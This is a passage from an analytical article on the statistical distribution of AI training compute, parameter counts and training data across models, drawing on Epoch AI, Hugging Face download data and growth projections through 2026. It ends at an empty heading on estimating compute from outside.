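The shape of the distribution showed no trend, but Epoch found that it differed greatly between individual years. Replacing the pooled histogram with the distribution from 2010 or from 2017, two years with very different shapes, can change the predicted number of models above a threshold by up to a factor of two. Since nobody knows in advance what shape a future year's distribution will have, a forecast from the pooled shape carries at least that much uncertainty, in addition to any uncertainty about growth.

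Pooling also makes the top of the histogram sensitive to a single outlier. The model that rose furthest above the trend line in fifteen years gets the value 1, so one exceptional model would make all the others look small. Epoch separately estimates how many models have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and adjusts the histogram to match, rather than relying on the top of the pooled histogram.

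The historical median of that number is 3 models a year. The number has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, though Epoch describes the trend as weak. The number of notable models with a compute estimate has grown by 18% a year, so models near the frontier have become a smaller fraction of all notable models. The two studies agree on the general shape of the distribution, but continuing the 11% growth gives 11 models in 2030, fewer than the 14 to 16 that Kumar and Manning expect in each year to 2028.

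Epoch's scenario agrees with the equal-count formula. In its median case, the total compute of all models is about five times that of the largest run, so s is about 0.2. The formula then gives about 11.5 models (2.3 × 5) in the top order of magnitude, close to Epoch's count of 11. Epoch got that count by extending a trend in counts and the factor of five by adding up the compute of simulated models, without using Kumar and Manning's law.

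### Which curve fits?

Neither study settles on a named distribution. Kumar and Manning looked for a parametric family, a type of curve that two or three numbers describe completely, such as the lognormal. None clearly fit, so they worked with the allocation law instead. Epoch used its histogram directly. An earlier study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), measured how many standard deviations the logarithm of each model's compute lay from the average for models published within a year and a half of it. This method best suits compute that is lognormally distributed.

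It is hard to tell which distribution fits best, partly because many curves can fit 40 or so models a year. But the candidates imply quite different things about the largest models. The table below shows how many of 44 models, the number Epoch has for 2023, would fall close to the largest if they were placed at evenly spaced percentiles of each of three distributions (author's own calculation).

| | Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | Within 1 | Within 1.5 |
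|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning's count for 2023 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Log-uniform over five orders of magnitude | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Lognormal, spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Real samples scatter around these values, so the pattern across a row matters more than any single number. The counts for the lognormal and the power law rise by larger and larger steps moving down from the largest model, because both distributions thin out gradually towards the top. The observed counts rise by nearly equal steps, as the log-uniform's do. A narrower lognormal would put more models near the largest, but the steps would still grow. With a spread of 0.75 orders of magnitude, for example, the counts are 2, 8 and 17.

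In the 2023 data, the log-uniform distribution is the best of the three for the top one and a half orders of magnitude. Little can be concluded from the data below that range. A log-uniform distribution needs a lower limit, and at 11 models per order of magnitude, 44 models would cover four orders of magnitude. It is impossible to tell from a dataset of notable models whether the distribution of all AI models ends there or whether smaller models don't meet the criteria for notability.

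Some of the disagreement may also come from mixing years. On Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs from 2023 to mid-2025, 6 of the 25 estimated models are within one order of magnitude of Grok-3. The other 19 fall in the remaining two thirds of an order of magnitude above the 10^25 cutoff. That looks much more like a power law than like equal counts per order of magnitude. But most of those 19 were close to the largest model of their own year, and they are far below the top of the list only because Grok-3 came later. If every year's models were log-uniform and the upper limit rose 4.2-fold annually, the highest 0.62 orders of magnitude of the pooled data would contain models from the latest year only, the next 0.62 would contain models from two years, and the next from three. A curve fitted to all the years together would then have a thinning upper tail that no single year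 has.

The log-uniform distribution suits questions about one year's models, such as how many are within a factor of ten of the largest. Questions about all models released so far call for the pooled distribution, whose shape depends on how fast the frontier has been moving as well as on how compute is spread across models within a year.

### The data in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a newer fit of the allocation law, although the database has grown. Epoch AI was tracking more than 3,700 models in late November 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data. In a December note, Our World in Data counts 1,102 of them as notable. The highest compute estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is roughly twice Grok-3's figure from 19 months earlier. The seven highest estimates are all for models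 from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

But about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Epoch AI describes its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. Missing the largest models distorts this kind of fit the most. Adding a missing model the size of the leader would lower the leader's share from 40% to 29%, and if the missing model were larger than the leader, every relative size m in that year would be wrong.

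The definition of a notable model has also changed. Kumar and Manning's data counted a model as highly cited if it had at least 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now requires more than 5,000. A model can also qualify by its training cost, but that cost must now be at least $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. As the highest training cost rises, models that cost less than about a hundredth as much increasingly have to qualify in some other way. A gradient computed from the 2026 data could therefore differ from the old one even if developers divided their compute exactly as before.

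## How parameters and training data are spread

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so its spread depends on how much each varies and whether they vary together. Parameter counts vary widely. *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) lists 15 notable models that appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between mid-June and mid-July 2026. Their parameter counts range from 0.56 billion to 952 billion.

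### The average downloaded model

Most models on Hugging Face are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and the site's logs record which sizes people choose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. The mean size of a downloaded model rose 25-fold, from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose by about a quarter, from 326 million to 406 million.

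In 2025 the mean was therefore 51 times the median. At two bytes per parameter, a model of mean size takes up 42 gigabytes, too much for the memory of most laptops, while a model of median size takes up 0.8 gigabytes and fits on a phone. The mean is still the right figure for calculating how much data Hugging Face sends to its users, since that is a total, but it doesn't describe the model a typical user downloads.

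A few very large models can greatly raise the mean. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took 2.8% of downloads and DeepSeek-V3 took 1.0%. Each has 671 billion parameters. These two alone would bring the group's download-weighted mean to about 25 billion parameters, even if every other model had zero.

If model sizes were lognormal, the ratio of mean to median would imply that their spread doubled from 0.6 orders of magnitude in 2023 to 1.2 in 2025, and that about 92% of downloads in 2025 were of models smaller than the mean. These figures are rough because the real distribution has several peaks, but they show how the mean can rise 25-fold while the median hardly changes.

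The paper's abstract gives the increase as 17-fold, which is also correct, because it compares 2025 with all earlier years combined. The introduction wrongly gives the baseline as 2020. The 2025 figure is nearly 100 times even the mean for the whole period up to 2022, which was 215 million.

The mean is also less reliable than the median. Only 24% of the models came with a usable parameter count, so Longpre and colleagues estimated most of the others from file size. This is harder for quantized models, which developers have compressed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Their share of downloads rose from 4% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. A factor-of-two error in the size of the largest models would change the mean substantially but not the median.

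Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Automated software repeatedly fetches some small, old models, so Longpre and colleagues left out downloads of models more than a year old in some of their analyses. Hugging Face (2026) adds that small models dominate partly because developers release many more of them. When it compared only the ten most popular models in each size class, those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion.

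All-time figures are more lopsided. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's mid-year report, puts models below 1 billion parameters at 83% of all downloads and models above 100 billion at 1%. By those figures, the largest models add more to the mean size per download (over 1 billion parameters) than the smallest do (under 0.83 billion).

### A gap that closed

A smooth curve can also miss features in the middle of a distribution. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, examined 238 notable models and found that since 2020 there had been many language models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but hardly any in between.

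To test whether this was chance, they assumed that sizes follow an exponential trend with lognormal scatter, simulated 10,000 datasets and measured the widest gap in each. The probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone, it was 1 in 50, which is much weaker evidence against chance. The dataset included only the largest model from each paper, so it left out mid-sized versions such as the 62-billion-parameter variant of Google's PaLM.

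Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations for the gap in model sizes. The first was that a single server with 8 or 16 chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters, but larger models required difficult engineering to split the work between servers. Teams had to do this engineering however far they went past 20 billion, so they had little reason to stop at 30 billion. The second was GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier language model when it appeared in 2020. Anyone who wanted to beat it tried to build something at least as big. Neither explanation implied that the gap was permanent, and Villalobos and colleagues expected it to disappear within a couple of years.

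Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of 37 mostly open models from March 2022 to July 2025, includes eight with between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Among them are Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Emirati Falcon-40B, both from early 2023, and the Chinese Yi-34B from later that year. Developers had found that they could use extra compute to train on more data instead of building larger models. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 0.38 trillion tokens. LLaMA-65B had about a third as many parameters but was trained on nearly four times as many tokens, and its training took about 50% more compute.

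NLLB, a translation model that Meta released in July 2022, was the first of the eight. It has 55 billion parameters but uses only 3.7 billion of them for any one token, so whether it belongs in the gap depends on which figure we count as its size.

### Total and active parameters

NLLB is a mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind of sparse model. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each layer has 384 such experts, six of which process each token, plus one expert that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token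 takes.

In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters, so the total and active parameter counts are the same. A sparse model can therefore rank above a dense one by total parameters but below it by active parameters. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Moonshot AI's model card. If added to Epoch AI's table, it would rank first by total parameters, with almost three times as many as the next model, but behind six dense models by active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has almost four times as many active parameters as Kimi K3, and even BLOOM, which is four years older, has more.

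Outsiders can't simply derive the active parameter count from the total. Before Moonshot AI published the active count, the article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion, which equals the total multiplied by 16/896, the fraction of experts that each token uses. But every token also passes through parts of the model outside those experts, and the true figure was twice as high.

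Some models do not have a single active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes an answer. Its total is 552 billion, or 748 billion with a separate lookup memory. In training, the model predicts what follows each token, so 16 billion is presumably the right number for estimating compute. With 45 trillion training tokens, that gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total of 552 billion would give 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and move the model from below the EU's threshold to above California's.

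Counting active instead of total parameters would change the Hugging Face averages too. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have 37 billion active parameters each, so together they would add 1.4 billion to the mean for recent models instead of 25 billion. Part of the rise in mean size reflects the spread of mixture-of-experts models, and the arithmetic per token must have grown much less than the mean size.

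Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and usually don't disclose how many there are or how much data they used for training. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that parameter counts were easier to establish than training compute, because papers normally described a model's design. Researchers now have to infer a closed model's size from its behavior. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates size from how much well-known text a model can reproduce, using a method calibrated on 19 dense models of known size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound.

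### How much text models train on

Training set sizes vary much less than parameter counts. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) collects developers' own figures for leading open-weight models released since January 2024. Their token counts range from 0.2 to 40 trillion. Apart from two very small models at the bottom, all were trained on between 3.1 and 40 trillion tokens, a factor of 13. The total parameter counts of those same models differ by a factor of about 1,700.

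A developer can use the same text for every model it trains. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models range from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, and all trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the smallest had 60,000 tokens per parameter and the largest had 153.

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
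| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 45 trillion |

The highest token count in the table rose 11-fold between March 2022 and July 2024 and reached 40 trillion nine months later. In the 17 months after that, it rose by only an eighth. Developers of closed models rarely publish their token counts, so they may have trained on more tokens than the table shows. The counts also cover more than text, as one in eight of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tokens comes from data that includes images.

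### Why data has a firmer limit

A slowdown of this kind would not be surprising. A company with ten times the money can buy or rent many more chips, but it can't buy ten times as much public text, because people have written only so much. The supply of text also grows far more slowly than compute at the frontier, which has grown several-fold a year. Developers can get more tokens from the same supply mainly by repeating the text or generating new text from it.

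Repetition increases the token count without adding information. After enough passes, a model starts to overfit, which means it memorizes particular texts instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data. The experiments used models with at most 1 billion active parameters, so the effect could differ in size for frontier models. If it holds for them, repetition will help mixture-of-experts models least, and the largest open models now use that design.

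Synthetic data, or text produced by AI models, has no obvious upper limit. In *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on an earlier model, Moonshot AI describes using synthetic data to get more out of the available high-quality tokens. Developers vary widely in how much they use. Meta used none from other language models in the main training of Llama 3.1, while by Tramel's figures about half of the tokens for Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, were synthetic. The French company Pleias trained the two very small models at the bottom of the tracker only on synthetic text. It produced that text from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, for an average of 4 million training tokens per article.

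Four million tokens can't contain much more information about a subject than the article they came from, though they may present it in forms that are easier to learn from. DeepSeek's researchers therefore removed text from weaker models and poor machine translations for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, because they regard such text as "implicit duplication" that may do harm in long training runs. So the token count in the compute formula can keep growing, but the supply of tokens from which a model can learn something new grows more slowly.

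If token counts stopped at 45 trillion, further growth in compute would have to come from active parameters. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then need a model with 3.7 trillion active parameters, about 36 times as many as Kimi K3.

### Combining the two spreads (author's own calculation)

The logarithm of compute is the sum of the logarithms of parameters and tokens plus a constant, so the spread of compute follows from the other two. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means, and it is positive if models with more parameters than average also tend to have more tokens than average. A constant has no effect on spread, so

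Var(log C) = Var(log N) + Var(log D) + 2 Cov(log N, log D).

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could build one version with a tenth as many parameters and tokens, and another with ten times as many. Across the three models, parameters and tokens would each span two orders of magnitude, while compute would span four, from 5.9 × 10^21 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

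Compute does not have to be more spread out than parameters or tokens. If every developer had the same compute budget, more parameters would mean proportionally fewer tokens, and the negative covariance between them would completely cancel their variances. Determining which case is closer to reality requires data.

Epoch AI's table gives active parameters and training tokens for 33 of its 37 models. The standard deviations below are in orders of magnitude. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

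| | All 33 models, 2022–2025 | The 15 from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of active parameters | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of tokens | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Correlation | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of compute | 0.92 | 0.42 |

For all 33 models, the variance in log10 units is 0.222 for parameters and 0.388 for tokens, and their covariance is 0.118. The variance of log10 compute is 0.222 + 0.388 + 2 × 0.118 = 0.846, which gives a standard deviation of 0.92. One standard deviation is a factor of 3.0 for parameters, 4.2 for tokens and 8.3 for compute.

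About two thirds of that covariance comes from combining models from different years. The typical model from 2024 or 2025 had about twice as many active parameters as the typical earlier one and was trained on almost ten times as many tokens. Among the 15 later models, parameters and tokens are nearly uncorrelated, because most of the developers trained on similar amounts of text regardless of model size. Compute still varies more than either parameters or tokens in this group, but only because the two vary almost independently and their spreads add up.

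Data has grown faster than active parameters over the whole period. According to an August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla researchers recommended for making the best use of a given amount of compute.

That growth can't continue for long if useful text is running short. If all developers ended up training on the same number of tokens, the variance of log D and the covariance would both be zero, and compute would be exactly as spread out as active parameters. Developers who could generate good synthetic data could then exceed the rest in tokens as well as in parameters, and the spread of compute would widen again.

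## Why the spread is so wide and why it keeps moving

Most of the spread in training compute comes from differences in developers' budgets, which vary far more than the amount of text they can collect. A university group may train a model for a few thousand dollars, while Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Colossus, the data center where xAI trained Grok-3, cost about $4 billion.

### Compute as a product

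For a developer that buys its own chips,

C = money × chip speed per dollar × utilisation × duration.

An H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000 in Epoch AI's projection, including its share of the servers and networking. At $40,000 each, the 100,000 H100s in a cluster like Colossus would cost $4 billion. If they reach 40% of peak speed and run for 100 days, they perform 3.4 × 10^26 operations, about three-quarters of Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

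Height roughly follows a bell curve because many small causes add up. When causes multiply, their logarithms add up, so the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal arises this way only when there are many independent causes and none outweighs the rest, but the formula for compute has only four. Suppose money varies between developers with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, duration with 0.4, speed per dollar with 0.2 and utilisation with 0.15. If the four are independent, their variances add up to 1.22, and money accounts for 82% of the total. The distribution of compute would then have nearly the same shape as the distribution of budgets.

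Budgets themselves result from repeated multiplication. The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size, a rule now known as Gibrat's law. Suppose every developer starts with $1 million, and a coin toss each year either doubles or halves its budget. After ten years the median budget is still $1 million, but the mean is $9.3 million, because doubling and halving average out to a 25% gain each year. About one developer in a thousand has doubled its budget every year and has just over $1 billion.

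In this model the spread also widens forever. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.95 orders of magnitude after ten tosses and 1.9 after forty. Epoch AI found no clear trend in the shape of the compute distribution over fifteen years, so Gibrat's law can't be the whole explanation. The lognormal result is also sensitive to small changes in the model; Mitzenmacher's history of these models describes how adding a minimum size turns the lognormal into a power law.

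### A few large budgets, with a limit

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use it. A developer with ten times as many customers can therefore spend ten times as much on training for the same cost per customer. If the larger model attracts more customers, their payments help fund the next one.

Few organizations can raise the sums that Anthropic now spends on compute, and those sums are growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), an analysis by Epoch's Josh You, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

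Epoch AI estimates that hardware is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it to other companies, so a developer can train a very large model without owning a data center. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center from xAI, a competitor.

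Compute can be concentrated among a few developers without one of them being far ahead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025, so the smaller spender has been growing faster, contrary to Gibrat's law. This catching up helps explain why several models a year come close to the largest.

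The other reason is that budgets are limited. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by the same five companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Even with the money, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

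A lognormal has more models near the top if it has an upper limit. Without a limit, a lognormal with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude puts only about 2 of 44 models within one order of magnitude of the largest. If no model can be more than one standard deviation above the median, the same curve puts 5 of the 44 within half an order of magnitude of the limit, 11 within one and 18 within one and a half. Kumar and Manning counted 5, 11 and 17 models for 2023. The match is weak evidence because the limit can be placed to fit the counts, but it shows that multiplicative growth is compatible with many models near the top.

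Developers set this limit partly by choice, because they also need chips for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, these chips could perform the 9.4 × 10^26 operations estimated for GPT-6 Astra in 16 days. Doing the same work in 100 days would take about a sixth of them. A developer that used half of its chips for one run, instead of a sixth, could therefore triple the upper limit without buying more chips.

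### Many years in one chart (author's own calculation)

A chart of all AI models since 2010 covers a much wider range than a chart of one year's models, because the largest models of 2010 were tiny by today's standards. In Epoch AI's 2025 projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models with a compute estimate grows by 18%. For simplicity, we can assume that every model is as large as the largest of its year, and that this year has 100 models.

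| Models from | Number | Size relative to this year's |
|---|---|---|
| this year | 100 | 1 |
| last year | 85 | 0.22 |
| two years ago | 72 | 0.047 |
| three years ago | 61 | 0.010 |
| four years ago | 52 | 0.0022 |

Each row is 0.66 orders of magnitude below the previous one and has only 15% fewer models. The pooled models are therefore spread almost evenly on a logarithmic axis up to this year's size, with none above it.

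In continuous form, let B be the size of today's largest model, g the growth rate of size (ln 4.6, or 1.53) and ν the growth rate of numbers (ln 1.18, or 0.17). A model of size x is ln(B/x)/g years old. The number of models per unit of ln x is then proportional to

(x/B)^(ν/g) = (x/B)^0.11 for x ≤ B.

If the number of models released each year stayed constant, ν would be zero and the distribution would be exactly log-uniform. Instead, each order of magnitude holds 28% more models than the one below it, so the top one would account for 92% of all the compute. This is close to the 90% that Kumar and Manning's law gives for a single year. Growth over time and differences between developers can produce nearly the same curve, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

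Real models from a single year differ by several orders of magnitude, so the curve for all years combined falls near the frontier, as it does in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. If each year's models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, the curve is nearly flat only at four or more orders of magnitude below the frontier. The flat curve still describes models that hold the same relative position in their year, such as the largest model from each year.

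Pooling models from different years explains most of the spread in the all-time chart. From 2010 to 2026, growth of 4.6-fold a year moves the frontier by 10.6 orders of magnitude. Pooling explains none of the differences between models released in the same month.

### Why Reed's explanation doesn't carry over

The same two growth rates appear in a well-known explanation of power laws, which the statistician William Reed published in 2001. New cities keep appearing, and each grows by a random percentage every year. If the number of cities grows exponentially, most of them are young and small, while a few are old and have had a long time to grow. Leaving out the randomness, with m as the size of a new city, the share of cities above size x is

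P(X > x) = (m/x)^(ν/g).

This is a power law with α = ν/g. If the number of cities grows at the same rate as their populations, α is 1, which is not far from Newman's estimate of 1.30 for American cities.

Cities keep growing after they are founded, so the oldest tend to be the largest. A model's training compute, however, is mostly fixed at release. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and that figure has not changed. Developers sometimes train a finished model further, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1, but they normally start a new and larger model to reach the frontier, so the newest models tend to be the largest.

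The exponent for AI models therefore has the opposite sign. In Reed's population, larger sizes become gradually rarer, with no upper limit. If all the AI models are near the frontier of their own year, the pooled models become slightly more common as size increases, up to the current maximum. A power law fitted to all models released so far would predict a few that are far larger than today's largest, but under this mechanism larger models appear only with next year's budgets.

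### What makes the frontier grow

Compute is a product, so its growth rate is the product of its factors' growth rates. Epoch AI's 2025 projection for the largest training run uses the growth rates below. Each factor's share of the total growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the logarithm of the total growth rate.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in hardware | about 3.1-fold | 75% |
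| Chip speed per dollar | 1.3-fold | 17% |
| Duration of the run | 1.13-fold | 8% |
| Training compute | 4.6-fold | 100% |

Chip speed has been rising about 1.4-fold a year, but chips have also become more expensive, so speed per dollar rises more slowly. Epoch inferred its figure for investment growth, "about 3x", by dividing the other two factors out of the trend in compute, so any error in those factors also affects the investment figure.

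The 8% share for longer training runs is a forecast. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the training time 1.53-fold, so longer runs account for a third of the growth. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had data on it. The three main factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute that Epoch measured directly, because different models lack different data. For the models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

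The disagreement over duration affects how much of the growth is attributed to investment. Dividing the 4.6-fold growth by 1.3 for better chips leaves 3.5-fold growth for investment and duration together. If duration grows 1.13-fold, investment must grow 3.1-fold. If duration grows 1.4-fold, the rate Epoch AI measured for leading language models since 2020, investment must grow only 2.5-fold. The combined figure of 3.5 is more reliable than either part, and it agrees with the annual growth in training costs that Epoch reports on its *Trends in AI* page.

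Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because technology improves while they are under way. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years earlier, with older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that chip speed per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and that the efficiency of training methods improves threefold, or 4.05-fold combined. If the developer can't upgrade during the run, its useful output is proportional to

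L × 4.05^(−L).

This is largest when L = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch's central estimate. A 12-month run would achieve about 6% less and an 18-month run about 30% less. Epoch gives a range of 6 to 14 months for the longest worthwhile run because the pace of improvement in methods is uncertain. If the trend since 2020 continued, the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year until then, losing the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs would reduce growth to 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

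### Moving the curve and bending it

If every developer trained a model 4.6 times as large as last year's, the whole distribution would move up by 0.66 orders of magnitude. Its location would change, but the models' relative sizes, the largest model's share and the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest would stay the same. If only the leading developer did so, the gap between its model and the rest would grow, and the distribution's shape would change too.

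Epoch AI's data contain both kinds of change. In 2024, it compared the growth in training compute of all notable models with that of frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest so far at their release. In the data up to June 2020, compute grew 6.9-fold a year for frontier models and 3.2-fold for notable models, so the gap between them widened. After 2018, frontier growth slowed to about the same rate as that of all notable models, roughly fourfold a year.

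Epoch's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Researchers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP, after which they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Some of the early difference may also be an artifact. As more models come out every year, the ten largest become a more exclusive group even if the shape of the distribution stays the same. That might help reconcile these growth rates with Epoch's later finding of no clear trend in the shape.

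Forecasts from the 2010 and 2017 shapes differ by a factor of two. Growth changes the distribution's location, and how long it takes to have an equally large effect depends on where the threshold is. Suppose a year has 11 models in each order of magnitude, as in 2023. If the threshold is one order of magnitude below the largest model, 11 models exceed it. After a year of 4.6-fold growth, the threshold is 1.66 orders of magnitude below the new largest model, and 18 models exceed it. The number doubles in about 18 months, so the uncertainty about shape matters about as much as a year and a half of growth. If the threshold starts three orders of magnitude below the largest model, doubling takes four and a half years, and the shape matters much more than an extra year of growth.

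### Growth in 2026

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the further slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

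Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. If this growth and the growth in chip supply both continued at their current rates, the largest run would use twice as large a fraction of the new chips each year. The chips in operation at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 16 million H100s, could perform roughly 2 × 10^29 operations a year at 40% of their peak speed. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is only 0.5% of that. If the fraction doubled every year, it would take about eight years for the largest run to require the whole supply.

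The leading developers will run short sooner, because they use most of their chips for other things. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than the total. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips could keep growing for years.

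Electricity may be a tighter constraint than money. When Epoch AI added up the power needed for all the training runs in its 2025 projection, the total for 2030 was implausibly high. It therefore cut its median estimate of the hardware cost for the largest run in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The revised projection still requires around 50 gigawatts for training, about half of what Epoch expected all AI data centers to have by then.

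According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase per year. The largest data center in November 2026 was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than five times the highest estimate of the computation used to train any model.

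That highest estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, implies very different growth rates depending on which earlier record holder it is compared with. The last column allows for a factor-of-3 error in Astra's figure.

| Compared with | Training compute | Growth per year to September 2026 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.9-fold | 1.9 to 4.3 |
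| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6-fold | 0.8 to 3.1 |

Grok-3 used nine times as much training compute as Gemini Ultra and came only 14 months later, so starting from Grok-3 makes later growth look slow. Starting from GPT-3 makes the result less sensitive to such jumps, but growth is still below fivefold a year, and even below the 4.3-fold a year that Our World in Data reports for notable models since 2010. In 2024, Epoch AI showed that growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 roughly predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. For September 2026, the same calculation gives 1.9 × 10^27 to 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or two to eight times the estimate for Astra.

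The largest runs may have slowed down, or the largest models may be among the many recent ones without a compute estimate.

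## Measuring the largest models

AI companies usually keep the training compute of their largest models secret for competitive reasons, so the models that matter most for totals and records have the least reliable figures. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It rated its estimates for nine of them as high-precision, and none of those nine came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It rated another 14 as low-precision and the remaining ten as speculative, including eight with no figure. Epoch also identified 22 models that were probably below 10^25 FLOP but might have been above it.

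### Estimating compute from outside

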